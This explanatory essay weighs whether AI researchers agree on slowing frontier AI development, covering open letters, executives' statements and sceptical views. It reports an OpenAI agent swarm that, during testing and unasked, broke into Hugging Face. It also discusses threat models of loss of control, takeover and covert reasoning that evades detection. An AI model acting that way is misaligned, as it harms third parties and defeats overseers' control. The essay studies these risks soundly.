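# Are AI researchers united behind calls to slow AI development, and how can genuine consensus be told from coordinated positioning?

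## Who is being counted, and what they are asked to agree to

People who work on artificial intelligence have argued publicly since at least 2023 about whether to slow its development. In September 2026 the heads of the frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, joined the debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed, and reporters treated agreement among such rivals as news in itself, as in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within hours, people were questioning their motives, according to Huang and Isaac in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President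 Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". The Indian Express reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called them "a cartel by any other name".

Replies like these mix up three questions: whether Amodei believes what he wrote, whether Anthropic would gain if the industry did as he asks, and whether AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. A yes to one leaves the other two open. Days before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AI labs were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. If he is right, the labs have a financial interest in the warnings, but someone would still have to study the models to learn whether the security problems exist. An Anthropic researcher also resigned that month with a dire warning about the technology.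 His resignation is decent evidence that he meant the warning but very little evidence that it was correct.

Most of the people who made headlines that week were executives, though, and the disputed claim is usually about researchers. Nobody can say whether AI researchers are united without specifying which researchers they mean and what those researchers are supposed to agree on.

### Which researchers

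In the broadest sense, an AI researcher is anyone who publishes AI research. This includes professors, doctoral students, company scientists and many people whose work, on medical images for example, never involves a frontier model. This is by far the largest group, and surveys usually try to reach it.

The technical staff of frontier companies are a smaller group. They work with models that outsiders have not yet seen, and they are paid by the firms whose speed is at issue. The best public count of those willing to speak comes from an open letter of July 2026, in which employees asked for the means to slow AI down. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on its first day and counted 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from elsewhere. Not all of them do research; the signers include a recruiter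 and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. Another 267 people gave only their employer, so outsiders cannot check what they do. The list also does not show how many colleagues read the letter and did not sign.

Safety specialists study how AI systems fail, deceive people or escape human control. Some work at AI companies, others at universities or at independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. They know the evidence on these risks best, but many chose the field because they already thought the risks were serious. Their agreement that the risks are serious is therefore weak evidence of what researchers in other areas, such as computer vision, think.

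There are only a handful of executives. They matter because they can change the speed of development, and several of them have scientific careers behind them, but agreement among five chief executives represents only five people. Prominent laureates are about as few. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in the rise of deep learning, have endorsed warnings that newspapers then attribute to "AI scientists". A prize is a good reason to listen to the winner's argument, but it doesn't make the winner a representative of the profession.

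One person can belong to several of these groups at once. Dawn Song, who signed the July letter, is a Berkeley professor, a computer security specialist and a vice president of AI research at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. She could accurately be counted as an academic, a safety expert or an executive. Colleagues at one company can also appear to disagree. Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back in September against the idea of a coordinated slowdown, according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Strictly speaking, their positions are compatible, because Zhao asked for the ability to slow down and Zuckerberg declined to slow down in concert with his rivals. Much of the apparent agreement and disagreement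 about AI's speed disappears when one looks at the question each person was answering.

### What the signers asked for

The best-known of the recent requests is also the oldest, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not move quickly. Most AI research would have carried on as before, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter also requested new regulators, liability for harm and public funding of technical safety research. A researcher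 who supported the funding but opposed the pause could not sign for the funding alone.

More than 1,100 people, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) covered it. By August 2026 the total was 31,810. Anyone can sign through the institute's website, so the total does not measure opinion among researchers. No frontier company carried out the pause, and Musk founded his own, xAI, in 2023.

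Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a statement that almost anyone worried about AI could sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity "should be a global priority", alongside work against pandemics and nuclear war. The centre wanted people who had kept such worries to themselves to learn how many others shared them. TIME reported that Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton signed, along with hundreds of other scientists and experts. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff confirmed each signer by email or personal contact. This makes the list better evidence of who agreed than an open web form could be.

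It is weaker evidence of what they agreed to do, because the sentence contains no policy. Someone who thinks it is safest for a careful company to build powerful AI first can sign it in good conscience, and so can someone who wants that company shut down. The statement also drew suspicion early, with a Los Angeles Times (2023) headline raising the possibility of a marketing ploy on the day of its release.

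In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further. Its new statement, printed in full in its announcement, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". At release the statement had more than 700 signers, including Hinton, Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, according to the AFP report *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (SpaceDaily, 2025). The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates, and by August 2026 the institute's site showed 134,015. Such a broad list helps a political campaign but makes it harder to tell what researchers think, since most of the signers must be from outside the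 field.

People who signed the same sentence disagreed about its meaning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Daily Beast reported. Another signer, a scientist writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The remaining two requests date from 2026. In their July letter, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means controlling the speed of frontier development without committing to stop. In September, Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown. The table orders all the requests roughly by how much they would constrain the companies.

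| Request | What a supporter has to accept | What a supporter can still reject | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: rank extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war | The risk is real and deserves serious effort | Every measure in the rows below | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 |
| Fund safety research | Too little work goes into making AI safe | Any change of speed | One clause of the letter from the Future of Life Institute, March 2023 |
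| Build the tools to slow down later | A slowdown may become necessary, and an improvised one would go badly | Slowing down now, or ever | Employees' letter, July 2026 |
| Slow down now by agreement | Capabilities are already outrunning safety work, and rivals can hold each other to a deal | A halt; slowing down alone | Amodei, September 2026 |
| Pause for a fixed time | The largest training runs should stop, by government order if necessary | Any limit after the pause ends | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 |
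| Prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met | Nobody should build it before scientists and the public are satisfied | Limits on less capable AI | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |

The order is rough because the requests differ in kind as well as in strength, so someone who signs one near the bottom of the table is not committed to everything above it. A prohibition on superintelligence could last for decades and still let a company improve a tool for reading X-rays at any speed. A six-month pause ends on a known date but would have stopped work that was under way. Someone might also back the prohibition but refuse the seemingly milder agreement among companies because it leaves those companies in charge of the pace.

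### How one person can say yes and then no

Two comments that signers attached to the July letter show that people with different views can agree to the same request. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but that having the option to slow down was "a no-brainer". David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. akrolsmir counts each of them once, though they might well have disagreed if the letter had asked for a slowdown today.

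Amodei's own record covers most of the table. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the employees' letter in July 2026, and in September he asked for a slower pace. He has also written that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible.

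These answers are consistent. Amodei holds that extra time is useful only if researchers can do something with it. By his account, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so a year or two of study could prevent a great deal of harm. Amodei is explaining his 2023 position three years later, and he came to favor delay only after his company had reached the front of the field. That timing may reflect his own interests, but it does not make his positions inconsistent.

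Altman, by contrast, appears to have given different answers to much the same request. He signed the extinction statement and told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was describing technological change as gradual and manageable, and in September 2026 he supported slowing down. New York Times reporters listed him and Musk under "shifted" in their survey of the camps, which appeared in Business Standard as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. Someone with a steady view may still answer different requests differently, but when the request is much the same, a different answer means that either his mind or his circumstances have changed, and a list of signatures cannot show which.

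### Why the question came back in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of advice. The more general one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so each advance helps produce the next. The term applies even when people oversee the work. Alex Cloud, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described an early form of it in his comment on the July letter. He said that a year before, he wrote his own code and used Claude, the company's model, for suggestions, but now he gives high-level instructions while Claude runs the experiments.

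A hypothetical example shows why this would worry people who test models for safety. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build one generation of model, and each generation does enough of the work to cut the time for the next by a third. The next generation takes eight months, the one after that a little over five, then about three and a half. The total never exceeds three years, however many generations follow. Now suppose that a thorough safety study always takes six months. By the third generation, the new model is finished before the study of the previous one. In practice, some parts of the work may not get faster, such as building data centres or running experiments that take a fixed time, and then the acceleration levels off. If the models also speed up safety research, it may never fall behind. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how strong these effects are.

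Amodei wrote that since roughly the summer of 2026 AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of this feedback, and that it was starting to happen across the industry. The companies are in the best position to know, but Sacks and Gomez question their motives, and outsiders have to rely on them for much of the evidence. The same feedback explains why so many of the requests involve agreement between rivals. A company that slows down alone could fall further behind every month while its competitors' models help build the next ones.

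His other reason was an incident in July 2026. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei acknowledged that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with a similar disposition could have caused a catastrophe.

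## The case that researchers' alarm is real and widely shared

People who take the calls for a slower pace at face value usually begin with the employees' letter of July 2026. Professors and campaigners had asked for restraint before, but a company could always reply that they didn't know what was going on inside its labs. The July letter came from people who work in those labs. On this view, their daily work with the most capable models has given them reason to worry, and they have spoken up even though their employers compete with one another and profit from speed.

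### What the employees signed

Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, an advocacy group, organised the letter and released it on 28 July as *Pacing the Frontier*. It is short, and its exact wording matters for interpreting the signatures.

The signers begin by acknowledging that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this is not guaranteed. They then report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Someone who thinks the companies are wrong could still accept that sentence, since it only describes what the companies believe. The signers then make their own claim that, although it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, there is "a real risk" that capabilities will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

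In the second paragraph, the signers say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" for security and oversight. But they explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing all frontier development together don't exist. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor the release of new models.

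They want to be able to pace only "the frontier of automated AI development", not AI in general, and they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They name no date, no level of danger at which pacing should start, and no body that would decide. They do not mention extinction.

The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, and its website soon showed 1,171. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gave 1,224 at about the same time, and the total later reached 1,386. An early estimate by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reprinted, put the signers at only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

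People who hold this view put more weight on who signed. The signatories include the chief scientists of three competing companies: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI and John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Google's signatories include Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment. (Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.) These people set research agendas and compete for the same staff. Mowshowitz noticed that one company, Musk's, was conspicuously absent.

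OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic, whose boss had signed the letter, pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement from the month before and welcomed the "broad agreement across the field". The endorsements make the letter more important politically, but they also mean that signing took a little less courage, at least for employees who knew that their boss approved.

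### One request, many degrees of worry

The letter's website carried 76 personal comments, which varied widely. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to build better AI reaches a critical point like a nuclear chain reaction. He wants the companies to coordinate to slow the race and thinks survival depends on it. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, was more measured. He expects new models every couple of weeks, each raising the consequences of misuse or misalignment, and worries that competition will shrink the margin for error.

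Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was even less sure. He wrote that he does not know whether or when anyone will need to slow development, but that failing to plan how to do it would be negligent. Schulman also supported preparation, but he wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He said he had signed because the statement helps create common knowledge, meaning that people share a concern, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. This matters because a company that privately wants to slow down is unlikely to propose it if it expects its rivals to dismiss the idea.

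Several signers described what they had seen at work, and their comments are the best support for the claim that the alarm comes from evidence. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan, after a decade in the field, wrote that progress kept surprising her no matter how often she revised her predictions. Dawn Song said two tests of hacking ability, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, a claim outsiders can check by running the tests. Although outsiders cannot check Rahtz's shock in the same way, his work measuring these systems makes him better placed than most to judge their progress.

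The comments don't show how common each attitude is, because only about one signer in fifteen left one, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment.

### Whether the wording bought the names

Mowshowitz thinks the letter attracted so many people because its drafters made three good choices. They separated preparing for a slowdown from carrying one out, used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might be. People could therefore sign without agreeing that it was time to act or sharing any particular view of the danger. He thinks a letter that claimed more would have drawn fewer signatures, and that this one struck the best available balance between strong claims and wide support.

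A sceptic can accept all of that and still conclude that the agreement is hollow. Supporting the development of unspecified tools, for use at an unspecified time by unspecified people, does not commit a person to much. Mowshowitz also overinterprets the signatures when he writes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Gao may be terrified, but Ball's comment sounds like prudence, and Jeremy Hadfield signed while thinking the current pace was not yet dangerous.

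The letter is vague about remedies but fairly definite about the problem. Nobody can honestly sign it while believing that our ability to control AI will easily keep up with its capabilities, or that a company worried about safety can just slow down by itself. Plenty of people in technology believe one or the other.

There is also some evidence of what signers accept when a proposal is detailed. Pachocki, Song and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, all signed in July. In September they put their names to a paper that proposes specific controls, including limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Amodei went further and asked for an immediate slowdown. These four were ready to support more than the letter's mild wording suggested, but the letter doesn't show whether the other thousand or so signers were too.

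Mild wording may also have been the honest choice for people who expected to change their minds. Mowshowitz wrote that before the attack on Hugging Face he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down, because the available methods were poor and it was too early. After the attack, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt and fix severe misalignment. He favoured building the tools both before and after the attack.

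### Amodei asks for a slowdown

On 12 September, six weeks after the letter, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title states his goal. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of AI development by AI itself. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one in that attack could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he is predicting what such a swarm could do, not what it will do, a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

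He also told the other frontier companies to act as if the attack had been their own, not just OpenAI's. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He would use the extra time to test more, improve day-to-day operations, and do more research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that if everyone slows together, no company has to give up its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead.

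The plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in order.

The first is embedded evaluators. Each company would give people from an independent body such as METR employee-level access all year round. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way. Evaluators do not slow anything down themselves, but no agreement to slow down would last long without them, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating will want to cheat too. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever the other companies did.

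Companies in democratic countries would next coordinate on safety standards and on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Parts of this are legally difficult and would need the government's support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei wants companies to begin with voluntary standards because legislation is slow.

Amodei's last step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, above all China's, but with conditions. According to The Indian Express, he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. He is in effect asking a competitor to slow down while restricting its means of catching up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run Global Times, which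 accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony. President Trump also refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### What the other executives agreed to

Altman gave the most concrete reply. He agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier, said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this matches the first step but falls short of endorsing the plan. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto.

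Musk then qualified his answer, saying he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is far from what Amodei asked for. His first worry, recursive self-improvement, happens mostly inside the companies before any release. If companies delay only their products and continue research at full speed, that process continues and the public sees less of it. The executives therefore agreed that there is a problem, and two of them agreed to let outsiders in, but Musk and Amodei seem to disagree on whether to slow the research itself.

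By November there was some progress on the first step. In his second essay, Amodei reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that the White House accord on superintelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommended similar measures across the industry. He also outlined a law with five elements, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Some of the sharpest criticism of Amodei came from people more worried about AI than he is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, objected that Amodei asserts without argument that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify racing to build the technology to set a good example. Mowshowitz is neither grateful for the campaign nor fooled by it, though one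 might expect the people most afraid of AI to be one or the other if the whole campaign were a marketing exercise.

### The argument in full

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), a paper dated 28 September, explains why automated research might run out of control in more detail than the letter or the essay has room for. Its 22 authors wrote it for a programme on AI policy at the University of Cambridge. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) also highlights Pachocki, Clark, Song, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. All 22 speak for themselves and not for their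 employers.

The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress squeezed into months or less. They argue that AI could greatly expand the research workforce, since only a few thousand people work on frontier AI today. Training a human expert takes decades, but a company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. The authors estimate that once AI systems reach the level of an expert researcher, the computers that one company already owns could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. Recursive self-improvement could then enlarge that workforce further.

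Evidence suggests that AI has begun, in a small way, to automate AI development. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported systems that routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (Exame, 2026) notes that as recently as 2023, the best systems could only manage tasks that take a person seconds. If the trend holds, by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months, though the authors call this extrapolation tentative.

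Qubit reports that in some of the models the authors cite, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

The authors say an explosion is far from certain. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists several things that could prevent one, such as limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns. Long training runs are another obstacle. Exame reports that training a large model takes three months or more. At ten times today's speed, three months would contain two and a half years of progress at the current rate. To reach that speed, either training would have to become much shorter or most of the gains would have to come from improvements that don't require a big new model. The authors' preliminary view is that the feedback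 can overcome such obstacles, and this is where a well-informed reader could most easily disagree with them.

Another weakness in their evidence is that the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies themselves. Hinton and Barto can judge whether the conclusion follows from the figures, but their prizes do not help them audit the 26% figure. The paper's first recommendation would help, because it asks governments to place auditors inside frontier companies and to make the companies report how much of their research they have automated.

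They describe three kinds of danger. New technology could arrive faster than society can adapt to it, bringing AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and upheaval in the labour market. People could lose control of systems whose development they no longer oversee, which at worst might end in human extinction. And a company or country with a modest lead could gain a decisive one and escape the usual checks on power. Even the prospect of such a lead could start a war.

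Some of the authors' other proposals show what the July signers' "tools" might look like. Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, require companies to do automated research on isolated networks, and make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous experiment in a data centre. Countries could work out how to verify a slowdown agreement before they need one. According to Exame, the authors also warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except its favourite.

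Three Turing laureates and senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta agree on a mechanism, its dangers and a list of preparations. Like the July signers, they want agreements to pace progress "if needed", but they have not jointly asked anyone to slow down now.

### What insiders say one at a time

A joint text includes only what everyone involved could accept, and some of the same people are blunter on their own. Early in September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone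 within the next decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, has published the longest such statements, in filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

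Nanda said he would leave his job if he did not think his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the twelve who had worked at Anthropic, left because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* sets out the limits of the series, which Palisade openly acknowledges. Palisade's staff approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade has published twelve of the 22 interviews it filmed, and the other ten might change the picture. The series is close to useless as a sample of opinion inside the companies, but it is better evidence of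 sincerity. These people gave their reasons at length, on camera and under their own names, and some still work with colleagues who do not come across well in the interviews. The gap between 10% and 50% also points to sincerity, because people reciting an agreed message would probably have agreed on a number.

Paul Christiano is perhaps the most interesting example, because he changed his mind. He led alignment work at OpenAI and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. For years he expected AI to take off fairly gradually and thought people would make it safe. In September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

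By November Christiano had joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets safe. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American labs could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. The pause he wants goes further than the July signers' request and, for research on algorithms, further than Amodei's.

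### From agreement to evidence

People who hold this view give weight to who is issuing the warnings. As Axios put it, "The calls are coming from inside the house". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete with one another, and their employees, many of whom hold shares, do better when the companies grow. On this view, if such people still converge on the same warning, the most likely explanation is that they have looked at the same facts and found them frightening.

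People generally believe a statement more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests, and this inference is basically sound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chief scientist would call for a slower pace eight times in ten if the evidence inside the company were alarming, and only once in ten if it were not. Hearing the call should then raise the odds that the evidence is alarming by a factor of eight. Now suppose the company also stands to gain from the call, so the scientist would make it four times in ten even without alarming evidence. The call then only doubles the odds, which makes it much weaker evidence. In both cases, the scientist could also be honest but have misread the data.

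Much therefore depends on whether the warnings really go against the speakers' interests. A company that slows down alone falls behind, but it may not if all its rivals slow down too, particularly if it is already ahead. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing around the time its chief executive was urging restraint. Investors might punish a company for promising to go slower or favor it for looking responsible, and until someone works out which, nobody can say how much the warning hurt Anthropic.

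The speakers also need to have reached their views more or less separately, but the same names recur across the documents. Pachocki, Clark and Song appear on both the letter and the paper. Amodei signed the letter and built his essay around it. He and Christiano also wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016. Because the five documents come from an overlapping group of acquaintances, they contain fewer than five separate judgments, though this doesn't make those judgments wrong.

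The claim that alarm is "widely shared" also covers people who did not sign. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without serious harm to society. Many of them may have changed their minds over the summer, when AI agents attacked a real company, or the worried minority may just have become louder. Signatures and interviews cannot show which happened, because both come only from people who want to speak.

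The argument also depends on insiders worrying because of what they see, rather than because worried people are more likely to become insiders. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier labs. We would expect this difference if the labs' unreleased models are alarming, but also if people who already believe in explosive growth are the ones who apply to work there. Someone like Christiano, who became more worried after years in the field, is better evidence for the first explanation than someone who arrived worried, but it would take many more such people to settle the question.

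The warnings are easier to believe if the people who make them act accordingly. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits in several states. Irving told Reuters, according to Smartmania, that the companies exaggerate how much of their difficulty is a coordination problem, and that any of them could simply stop. If he is right, the July signers' explanation of why nobody slows down alone is at least partly an excuse, even for companies whose fear is real.

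## The case that researchers are divided

Most AI researchers have signed none of these documents, but some of them may firmly disagree while others never read the request. Better evidence of division comes from researchers who have publicly explained why they won't join the calls. Some of their reasons undercut others, so they can't simply be added together into one large objection. For example, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, China would gain little by overtaking America in language models, and fear of China is a poor reason to keep racing.

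### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative to the alarmed view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, acting for itself and perhaps becoming superintelligent.

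Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable model and its effects on the world, good or bad. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a more capable model does little to shorten those steps. He therefore expects AI to transform society over decades, which would leave people time to shape the result.

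This argument works best if AI causes harm after people adopt it. The Hugging Face attack did not fit, because the agents were still in testing and no customer had adopted them. Two days after Amodei's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, admitted that they had given too little attention to dangers during a model's development and testing. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

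They kept the rest of their framework. They see the 2026 incidents mainly as a security failure, and they distinguish two ways of preventing another: alignment, which changes the model so that it is less likely to do harm, and control, which puts safeguards around the model to limit the damage if it misbehaves. They think OpenAI could have prevented the attack with existing control methods, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and companies organised to use them. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

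Kapoor and Narayanan even say that standards for how companies govern themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier". They mean getting companies out of the habit of moving fast and breaking things, which is quite different from Amodei's agreement on how fast capabilities may grow. Someone counting supporters of pacing could include Kapoor and Narayanan or leave them out.

Their main remaining disagreement with the alarmed is about warning signs. They think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because rogue behaviour became obvious and widely known while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. If that pattern holds, people will get many small warnings before a large disaster. Many safety researchers fear that agents will learn to reason covertly, in which case people will catch only the clumsy ones. Both sides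 would expect clumsy, visible incidents to come first, so the incidents of summer 2026 don't show which side is right.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control can suffice without alignment. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of runaway AI. Slow adoption offers the least reassurance about recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use its own model to build the next one without waiting for hospitals or other outside customers to adopt it.

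That makes it important to know how much research AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence in August that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, according to *at a glance*, the list of their essays. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two case studies, in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the companies have released stronger models since, but at least people outside the companies ran the test.

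### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument, which does not depend on AI being a normal technology. In July 2024, two years before the current wave of alarm, they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify.

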